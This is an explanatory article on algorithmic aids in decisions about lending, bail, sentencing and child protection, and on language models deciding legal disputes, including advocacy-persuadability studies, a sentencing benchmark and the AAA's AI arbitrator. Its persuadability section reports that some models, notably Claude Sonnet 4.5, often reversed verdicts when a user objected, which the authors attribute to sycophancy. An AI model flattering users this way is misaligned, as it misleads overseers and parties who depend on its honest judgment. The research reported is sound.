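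An ordinary refusal letter shows no trace of a prompt or an internal edit. A prompt is easy to keep and read, and a court could understand "use no bias" without an expert. But its wording doesn't show what effect it had. In Gemma 2B, for example, a request for fairness made the bias worse. An internal edit is a long list of numbers with a layer and a strength, so a judge would learn nothing by looking at it.

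Both become useful evidence if someone can run the decision again, which requires the lender to save the application, the exact version of the model, the full prompt, any edit to the model and the settings. Regulation B already makes lenders keep, for 25 months, the recorded information they use to evaluate a consumer's application. This arguably covers the prompt, but it's less clear that it covers an edit.

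With those records, an expert could switch the edit off, or change the applicant's name, and see whether the answer changed. This is a big advantage over a human loan officer, who would remember the first decision when judging the same person again. The test requires the lender to keep access to the old model, which is easier if the lender downloaded the model than if it rents it over the internet. An applicant who receives only the standard letter wouldn't know there was an edit to ask about.

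## Judges and child-protection workers who can override a risk score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person will wait for trial at home or in jail. In dozens of jurisdictions, the judge sees a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures paid scientists to develop. The PSA is much simpler than a language model that assesses mortgages, and a defence lawyer could recompute it by hand. The judge is free to disregard the score.

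### From nine facts to a recommendation

The PSA uses nine facts: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, and seven details of their record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and flags people at higher risk of arrest for a violent crime. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each fact.

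Dana, an invented defendant, is 21 and under arrest for shoplifting. She has another non-violent charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction. She missed one court date last year and has never received a jail sentence.

| Fact about Dana | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest | Points for a violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
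| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result after conversion | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

Even with a score of 5 out of 6, most people avoid a new arrest. In California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts their chance of doing so at 55%, and the chance that someone with Dana's other score will come to court at 73%.

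The scores don't include a recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own release rule, usually a grid that assigns a level of supervision to each pair of scores. The table applies the grids of the City of New Orleans and Calaveras County to Dana and to two variations on her case.

| Case | Scores for missing court and new arrest | New Orleans, levels 1 to 5 | Calaveras County, levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
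| Dana | 4 and 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Dana, if the missed court date was a clerical error | 3 and 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Dana, if she were 23 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 1 |

The level numbers aren't comparable between the two places, because each attaches its own conditions to them. But the table shows that changing the score and changing the release rule are separate ways to change a recommendation. Correcting the court record lowers Dana's scores and her level in both places. Being two years older lowers one of her scores, but she would be treated differently only under Calaveras County's rule. Either place could also move her down a level without changing her scores by rewriting one cell of its grid, but this would change the recommendation for everyone else in that cell too.

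The PSA's designers chose the facts and the points, and local courts can't alter them. Local officials control the release rule, and the judge makes the decision. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids assessors to calculate the scores by hand, to avoid mistakes, and requires them to show the person's result for each of the nine facts on every report.

A release rule can matter more than the score. If Dana had two earlier arrests with pending charges instead of one, her scores would stay the same, because the PSA records only whether any charge is pending. But under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), the preliminary recommendation would be against release, whatever her scores. The PSA's sponsors advise against such a rule. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success* tells local officials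 that the grid should never include detention.

The sponsors' guidance on serious charges is less consistent. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* notes that someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, and that many places therefore tell judges to consider a stricter level. The same group's *Responsible Use of the PSA* says that a grid should not automatically raise the level for a serious charge, and leaves such cases to the judge.

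Judges may pay more attention to the facts than to the scores. In interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges looked first at the class of charge and the violence flag. One only glanced at the risk scores and was more interested in the details behind them. Others sometimes deferred to the recommendation, particularly when the scores were very high or very low.

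### The outcomes nobody observes

If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody will know whether she would have come back to court. This makes it hard to tell whether judges override risk scores well. Researchers call this the selection problem, because they can only observe how defendants behave if the judge releases them.

When a judge overrides a risk score and jails someone, court records can't show whether that person would have been arrested again if released. Suppose a score recommends releasing 100 people, and a judge releases 80 and jails 20. Eight of the 80 are arrested again. If the 20 were no different from the 80, about two of them would have been arrested too, so the judge jailed about 18 people needlessly. But if the judge noticed real warning signs, perhaps 12 of the 20 would have been arrested.

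The uncertainty can be too large to show whether judges do better or worse than an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) calculated the share of judges in one city who did worse than an algorithm. Using only the observed outcomes and extreme assumptions about what everyone in jail would have done if released, it found that the share was between 0% and 98%.

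Judges face the same problem when they try to learn from experience. They may read in the newspaper about someone dangerous they released, but they get no sign that they were wrong to jail someone harmless, so experience alone could easily make them too strict.

### A trial in Dane County

The first randomized trial of a risk score in a real criminal court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a written promise to return to court.

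*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,891 people from the first year. The PSA barely changed the overall pattern of decisions. Judges gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people whose scores they couldn't see and 705 of the 948 whose scores they could. The PSA may have made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

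*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later analyzed slightly updated data from the same year to test whether the PSA made judges' decisions more accurate. Judges agreed with its recommendation in about 70% of cases when they couldn't see it and 75% when they could. Seeing the recommendation did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

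Random assignment lets researchers make this comparison without knowing how the people who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Let $N$ be the share of all arrested people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, and let $G$ be the share who get one and do stay out of trouble. The share who face needless cash bail is $N-G$. Nobody can observe $N$, but chance decided which cases came with a PSA, so $N$ should be the same in both groups and cancels out:

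$$(N-G_{\text{with PSA}})-(N-G_{\text{without PSA}})=G_{\text{without PSA}}-G_{\text{with PSA}}.$$

In the first published counts, 494 of the 943 people (52.4%) in the group without the PSA got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) in the group with it. Needless cash bail was therefore about 0.7 percentage points lower when judges saw the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

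Evaluating the PSA on its own is harder, because no court used it to decide cases without a judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore used the available data to calculate the best and worst results it could have had. They could still show that following every PSA recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail than the judges' own decisions. Llama 3, an older language model, also made harsher decisions than the judges when given the same facts.

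Whether the judges or the PSA did better depends on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, as in the threshold rule. When the aim was to prevent missed court dates, the judges were clearly better if one needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date. When the aim was to prevent new violent crimes, they were clearly better if one needless cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as one such crime. Below these ratios the results were inconclusive, so the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio.

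The trial may have understated the PSA's effect. A judge who sees the score in every second case can learn what raises it and apply this to the other cases, which would make the two groups more alike. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 trials of algorithmic advice dealt with this kind of change in behaviour. Imai, Jiang and colleagues tested for it and found no sign, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) used simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how judges' biases can shift a trial's estimate.

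### Stricter judges in Utah

In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations were usually harsher than the judges' decisions. In a trial in four Utah counties, the judges were harsher. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from that trial, in which, as in Dane County, whether the judge saw the PSA was decided at random. Among people the PSA would have recommended releasing without bail, judges imposed cash bail on about 80% when they couldn't see the PSA and still on about 72% when they could.

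The PSA gives the same scores in both states, but the release rules and the judges differ, so it makes little sense to call the PSA itself lenient or harsh.

In Utah, the researchers could also address the selection problem in another way. Judges there made the first decision from documents alone, without a hearing. The researchers obtained those documents, so they could compare people who looked alike on paper but received different decisions. They also used a language model's internal representations to account for differences in how police officers described the arrests. The method assumes that anything else that influenced the judge's decision, such as a bad mood, was unrelated to the person's risk. This is more plausible when the judge never sees or hears the defendant.

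Imai, Shin and colleagues also criticise risk scores for predicting only what will happen after release. Suppose two people each have a 40% risk of a new arrest if the judge releases them without bail. Cash bail would cut the first person's risk to 10% and the second's to 38%. Both would receive the same risk score, although bail would barely reduce the second person's risk. Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depended on how one values these outcomes. The more harmful one considers cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA.

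### The few judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had its own risk tool, similar to the PSA. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A lenient judge will see more missed court dates and arrests than a strict one, even if both are equally good at assessing risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

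Some of those low-scoring people were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. They did this by comparing judges, since the court's rota assigned cases more or less by chance. Suppose one judge releases 80% of a low-scoring group, and 12% of those released miss court or get arrested. Another judge releases 90% of a similar group, and the figure is 14%. Extending that trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group. The true trend might not be straight, but many of the actual judges released nearly everyone in these groups, so the researchers didn't have to extend it far.

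On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. Angelova and colleagues report the same main result in the journal version of the paper.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, for defendants with similar scores and records. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked, much as loan officers did best when they learned something new about a borrower. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.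 In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

Courts could not reliably limit overrides to the best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but otherwise had backgrounds and experience similar to those of other judges. Teaching all judges to ask what a defendant can afford would be more practical, although nobody has shown that it would work.

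These judges also had little chance to learn anything for themselves. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the study is weak evidence of how well judges would do after a proper hearing.

The results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judges did better than the PSA. This may be partly because the studies tested different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA together with Dane County's release rule, which often recommended cash bail. Angelova and colleagues set aside the city's release rule and tested only how well the algorithm ranked people. A good ranking with a badly chosen cut-off can still produce bad recommendations, and changing the cut-off would be much easier than replacing the score.

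### Old habits and unequal overrides

Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using data on more than a million cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people they released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose.

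Kentucky's law also set a default recommendation based on the score. In a 2019 study, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override the default to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where human discretion widened a racial gap. Stevenson found that the scores had no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for regional trends, so it's less clear how much the unequal overrides affected who stayed in jail.

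Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), suggests that judges respond to the recommendation as well as to the prediction. It compared cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. The likely reason is that if someone commits a crime after release, the judge can say that release was the official recommendation.

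Fear of blame can also lead judges to follow the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests changed little, so the extra compliance under public scrutiny did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

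People may override a risk score for reasons other than risk. Virginia judges, who see a risk score before sentencing, were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but many people also think it makes an offender less blameworthy, and a judge may consider both. Race also predicted departures from the score, with longer sentences for Black defendants, which is much harder to defend.

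Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this research and conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They find little sign of automation bias among judges. Judges in Virginia used the scores less over time. The scores predict only fairly well. Six pretrial tools, including the PSA, had AUROC values of 0.64 to 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A judge with useful extra information therefore has plenty of room to improve on them.

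### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide one of the better demonstrations of human overrides. They screen calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. Since 2016, they have also seen a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, that estimates how likely the county is to later remove the child from home.

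For a time, a technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, and it displayed wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out the correct scores and examined how workers responded to the tool's real errors, which researchers can rarely do. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

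A worker could count as resisting a wrong score without noticing the fault. Suppose that a family's correct score is 6 but the screen shows 16. A worker who has heard the caller's account and looked up the family's history may see little reason for concern and decide against an investigation. Someone who ignored the tool altogether would also count as resisting it. But the researchers found that workers changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

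In 2022, Cheng and colleagues examined four years of these workers' decisions. As Lee and colleagues report, if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases it investigated would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations.

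A smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers made better decisions. If the algorithm overstated the danger to Black children, perhaps because their families had more contact with public agencies and so had longer records, the workers were correcting an error. If it didn't, they may have left some children at risk. This is hard to check because the county learns much less about families it doesn't investigate.

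Still, the workers had several advantages over many of the judges. They had a fresh account of what had happened and could look up a family's records themselves. The mid-Atlantic judges mostly worked from a report that already contained the score, and the Utah judges decided without hearing from anyone. Allegheny's workers also had to convince a supervisor before overriding some of the highest scores. Judges can usually override a score without convincing anyone, though a colleague's question might stop an override that rests on an out-of-state address.

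These comparisons are suggestive at best, because no study has given judges and child-protection workers the same task. Dane County's judges often heard from a defence lawyer and sometimes from the prosecution, and seeing the PSA still didn't measurably improve their decisions. To test whether explaining an override to a colleague helps, a court could require judges to do so in randomly chosen cases before the override takes effect.

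### A secret score and a written warning

Dana can dispute her PSA score because the points are public, but Eric Loomis could not dispute his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, in the same way. In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked him to a car used in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

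COMPAS's maker treated the weighting of the tool's inputs as a trade secret. *Pretrial Assessments*, from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA), quotes researchers who complain that the company refuses to share the tool's factors, weights and detailed validation. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process because he couldn't challenge the accuracy of the scores. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account and based his score on the behaviour of a group.

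In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal but limited what judges could do with the scores. A judge may consider them but may not use them to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning that:

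- the company keeps its method secret, so nobody can see how it weighs the factors;
- the scores describe groups of offenders and can't identify a particular person who will reoffend;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies had raised concerns that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool needs regular monitoring and updating as populations change.

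The court reasoned that Loomis could check the public records and his own answers to the tool's questions. This let him correct wrong entries, which can make a big difference, but he had no way to show how much an entry mattered. If Dana's missed court date is a clerical error, her lawyer can show that her scores should be 4 and 3 instead of 5 and 4, and name the release level that follows. With COMPAS, a lawyer who found the same error could only ask for a new score and trust the result.

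A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warning was unlikely to make judges more sceptical. The warning leaves out how serious the criticisms are, and judges generally lack the training to evaluate the tool and are under pressure to use such scores. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, a member of the court, agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

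The warning also doesn't specify how much a judge should adjust the score. Suppose a report gives a Black defendant a risk score of 8 out of 10 and includes a warning that the tool may overrate minority offenders. The right score could be 7, or 4, or still 8. The judge can ignore the warning, ignore the score or guess how much to lower it, and the defendant can't show that any of these choices is wrong without seeing the tool's weights.

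The limit on using the score is also hard to enforce. A judge can read the 8, settle on a longer sentence and then list the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record as the reasons. Both would probably justify some prison time anyway, so an appeal court would struggle to tell whether the score had added a year. The court would need to know what the same judge would have decided without seeing the score, which no one can observe.

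## Language models that decide legal disputes

While a risk score gives a judge one more thing to consider, a language model can read both sides' arguments, name a winner and write out the reasons, leaving a person only to approve or change the result. European law classes AI that helps courts decide cases as high-risk, and one of the risks comes from steerability. An overseer wants the model to change its answer when it has made a mistake, but the parties also write to the model and each wants to win. If the model readily changes its answer for its overseer, it may do so equally readily for the party with the better advocate.

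Human judges face the same tension. A hearing is pointless if nothing said there could change the judge's mind, but judges also have to assess the case themselves rather than always side with the better lawyer.

### How far advocacy moves a verdict

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), first released in April 2026 and later expanded, measured how easily advocacy persuades language models. It used 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Good advocacy can make the most difference in such cases because they have no agreed right answer.

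GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The researchers then paired arguments by different advocates and asked 20 model configurations for a verdict. The configurations varied in model size and amount of extended reasoning.

Chance decided which advocate argued which side, so each would win about half the time if advocacy made no difference. If two advocates meet $n$ times and win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of those cases, the judge's persuadability is

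$$p=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}.$$

This measure is 0 if the advocates do equally well and 0.5 if one always wins. For GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning, the most lopsided pairing gave 0.22, meaning the stronger advocate won 72% of the time. If the two sides swapped advocates, the party that originally had the stronger one would therefore have its average chance of winning fall from 72% to 28%, on the same facts and law.

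All 20 configurations were persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairings, the range was 63% to just over 90%. The table shows six of the configurations. The last three columns come from follow-up tests, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Verdict changed when the order of the sides was reversed | Verdict changed after an argument for the other side only | Same, but the model also saw its earlier verdict |
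|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano's verdicts were the least affected by the stronger advocate (first column), but this seems to be mainly because the model could hardly distinguish the two sides' arguments. Reversing the order of the sides changed 58% of its verdicts, while deciding by coin toss would have changed about 50%. When it was given only one side's argument, it usually ruled for that side.

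Gemini was the steadiest overall. The 11% of its verdicts that changed may reflect ordinary variation between runs. Without any arguments, it gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs on the same case would differ roughly 8% to 15% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so the 18% of its verdicts that changed are harder to attribute to ordinary variation.

The test in the last column most resembles human oversight. The model saw its own verdict, followed by a user's message arguing for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict five times as often in this test as when it saw the argument without its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can come from training a model to be helpful. If an arbitrator objects to such a model's draft, the model will often agree, but its agreement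 is little evidence that the objection was right.

More reasoning made the large commercial models slightly less persuadable in five of six comparisons. But it made several smaller models more persuadable, perhaps because it helped them identify the better argument.

A stronger advocate's advantage is more welcome if it comes from better legal points than from better writing. To test which mattered, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments made in the real case. An advocate with the summary beat the same model without it in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin, so legal content plays some part. Like the model judges, two law graduates who compared the arguments rated GPT-5.1 highest. But the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, and neither graduate did, so the model judges may have been responding to something that lawyers don't value. However,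 the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, which makes them an unreliable standard.

The study didn't put the same arguments to human judges, who presumably favour better advocates too. Nobody yet knows whether human judges do this more or less than these models do.

### A judge unmoved by sympathy

A party can also try to win with a sympathetic story. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether this works on GPT-4o. They gave it a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to Posner and Saran's summary in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025).

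The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Sympathy influenced the human judges. The decisions of GPT-4o, and of law students who had taken part in the same experiment, depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The result for the judges is much less certain than the model's because only 31 judges were spread over the four versions, while researchers can rerun the model as often as they like.

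Posner and Saran then tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the human judges. The first version of the paper reports little success, and the revised abstract reports none. An overseer apparently couldn't make the model more merciful by prompting it. The same rigidity would protect the opposing party when an advocate tells a moving story but has no legal argument.

Whether GPT-4o was the better judge depends on what judges are for. A formalist thinks judges should apply the law as it stands, and so would say the human judges made a mistake. A realist expects judges to notice when the law produces an unjust result, and might see their response to sympathy as a sign of experience. A Washington Post commentary, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' fallibility and their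 wisdom may be the same thing. Posner and Saran point out that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and few people would let students run a court. But a defendant may seem sympathetic only because a good lawyer presented him that way.

GPT-4o was released in 2024. In a later experiment on a more technical question, a GPT model again followed the law consistently, while judges made some errors. Neither experiment shows what a model does when the law itself tells the judge to consider the circumstances, as it often does in sentencing.

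### Between the rule and the circumstances

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on that kind of decision. The benchmark, released in October 2026, contains 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images, documents and the relevant law. For each case, the model has to give the charge, the type of outcome, the sentence and its reasons.

Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for every case. One gives the court's actual decision, another applies the statute to the facts without considering the circumstances, and the third is based on the story and uses legal grounds that the record doesn't support. A model's judgment counts towards whichever of the three has the closest outcome.

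To measure closeness, the researchers add a penalty for the wrong type of outcome to the difference between the sentences on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the court gave 12 months, the rigid judgment gives 36, and a model gives 24. The model is 12 months from each, but the logarithmic differences are

$$\ln\frac{25}{13}\approx 0.65 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{37}{25}\approx 0.39,$$

so it counts as rigid. (The formula adds 1 to each sentence so that it also works for a sentence of zero.)

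A second measure gives the direction of a model's mistakes. If $R$ judgments are closest to the rigid version and $U$ to the unsupported one, it is

$$\frac{R-U}{R+U},$$

which runs from +1, when every miss is rigid, to −1, when every miss is unsupported. These are the results for the 128 test cases, converted from percentages to counts:

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment | Direction of mistakes |
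|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend towards unsupported grounds and stronger ones towards the statute's default. This describes the mix of each model's mistakes and doesn't mean that stronger models are more rigid. GPT-5.6 made only seven rigid mistakes, while Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 15 each. The direction changes because the stronger models made far fewer unsupported judgments. GPT-5.6's +0.75 is also based on only eight mistakes.

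So the best of these newer models usually reach the same outcome as a court that weighed the circumstances, though GPT-4o's performance in the war crimes appeal might have suggested otherwise. The tasks are too different to conclude that the models have changed, because a sentencing court may consider the circumstances, whereas the appeal judges were supposed to ignore sympathy.

The scores are also almost suspiciously high. GPT-5.6 matched the court's exact sentence in 85% of cases, and two human judges may well agree less often than that. The researchers changed the participants' names and removed the outcomes, but the recordings were public, so some models may have read about the cases in training. The benchmark also treats the court's decision as correct. Because it compares only outcomes, a well-argued lenient sentence can count as unsupported if it is close to the wrong reference outcome.

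People can move a model along this scale without retraining it. Tu and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B in a procedure called JusticeAgent, in which separate agents establish each element of the offence from the evidence. Another agent then applies the law, using lessons from how courts had treated similar circumstances. Unsupported judgments fell from 39 to 7 and rigid ones from 19 to 12. Removing the fact-finding structure shifted the mistakes towards unsupported grounds, while removing the lessons shifted them towards the statute's default. An overseer could therefore adjust for each kind of mistake separately, which is more precise than asking a model to be more humane.

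### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private alternatives to court, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It first handled construction disputes between two parties who agreed to have the case decided on documents alone. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past awards (arbitrators' decisions). Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the service got its own rules on 18 February 2026. There is no hearing, and the AI selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, although the parties can object to the choice.

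The stages below follow the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page and National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

| Stage | What the AI produces | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of the claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties correct them |
| Case summary | The parties' positions, the key issues and a timeline | The parties comment, then the human arbitrator confirms the structure |
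| Analysis | Legal reasoning on each key issue | The arbitrator only |
| Award | A draft decision | The arbitrator edits, signs and issues it |

The parties can therefore correct the AI's account of what they said, but they never see its analysis or the draft award. If the AI has misread a clause in the contract, the arbitrator is the only person who can catch the mistake before the decision becomes final. Parties to an ordinary arbitration don't normally see a draft either, but there the arbitrator has to work through the reasoning to write it. Here the arbitrator starts with a finished argument for one side, like a doctor who sees an AI's diagnosis before examining the patient.

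A wrong decision in arbitration is hard to undo. Under several American Arbitration Association (AAA) rules, an arbitrator can correct clerical or computational errors in an award but can't reconsider who should have won, according to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*.

The AAA says its process is 20% to 25% faster than an ordinary documents-only arbitration and 35% to 45% cheaper. It published similar figures in October 2025, before the launch, so those came from testing. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives a much larger AAA estimate of the time saved, with cases taking 30–45 days instead of 60–75.

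The AAA has since opened the service to commercial disputes. The most useful figure would be how often the human arbitrator changes the AI's draft decision. Travers Smith, a law firm, notes that parties would want to know whether arbitrators confirm or overturn the AI's decisions. A rate near zero could mean that the drafts are excellent or that the arbitrators aren't checking them. To tell which, the AAA would also have to plant errors in some drafts, as researchers have done in studies of doctors.

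Unequal advocacy is a concern because small companies and people without lawyers make up nearly 40% of the AAA's commercial and construction cases, according to its *Faster. Better. Smarter*. The AI's summaries may help them by putting both sides' claims into the same clear form. In March 2026 the AAA also announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision using the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator. It could help a small builder see that a claim is hopeless before paying to bring it, but it could also give an advantage to a party that can afford to rehearse. The AAA hasn't published a test of how much the quality of a submission affects the draft award.

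Courts have barely begun to decide how much of the work an arbitrator may leave to a model. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party claimed that an arbitrator had handed his role to AI, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. A Canadian decision set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors. The AAA's process avoids part of this problem because both parties know about the AI and have agreed to its use.

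### Consistent verdicts and repeated mistakes

The main attraction of a model judge is that it could treat like cases alike. With human judges, the result can depend on which judge hears the case. If every dispute went to the same model, a builder in Ohio and a builder in Texas with the same contract and facts could expect the same award.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, offer some of the best evidence that language models can be both consistent and accurate. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest of the contract. Lay readers recovered the term about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. Different models consistently gave the same answer, even with different prompts. Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat such predictions as evidence that the parties can contest, rather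 than have models decide the case.

The same study shows a drawback of consistency. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual. Suppose 1,000 disputes include 100 unusual deals, and take "nearly perfect" to mean 99%. The models would get 9 of the 900 ordinary deals wrong and 40 of the 100 unusual ones, so the parties with unusual deals, a tenth of the total, would suffer about four-fifths of the mistakes. Those parties would still be better off with the models than with the human readers, who did worse even on unusual deals. But a second model would be a poor safeguard, because it would probably make the same mistake.

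Uniformity is more troubling when judges disagree about values. Competent judges split on all 15 of Suttle and Lillis's appeals. Higher courts and legislatures can see from such splits where the law is unsettled. A single model could give the same answer to each question thousands of times without anyone having chosen it. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the idea that language models make legal interpretation more objective.

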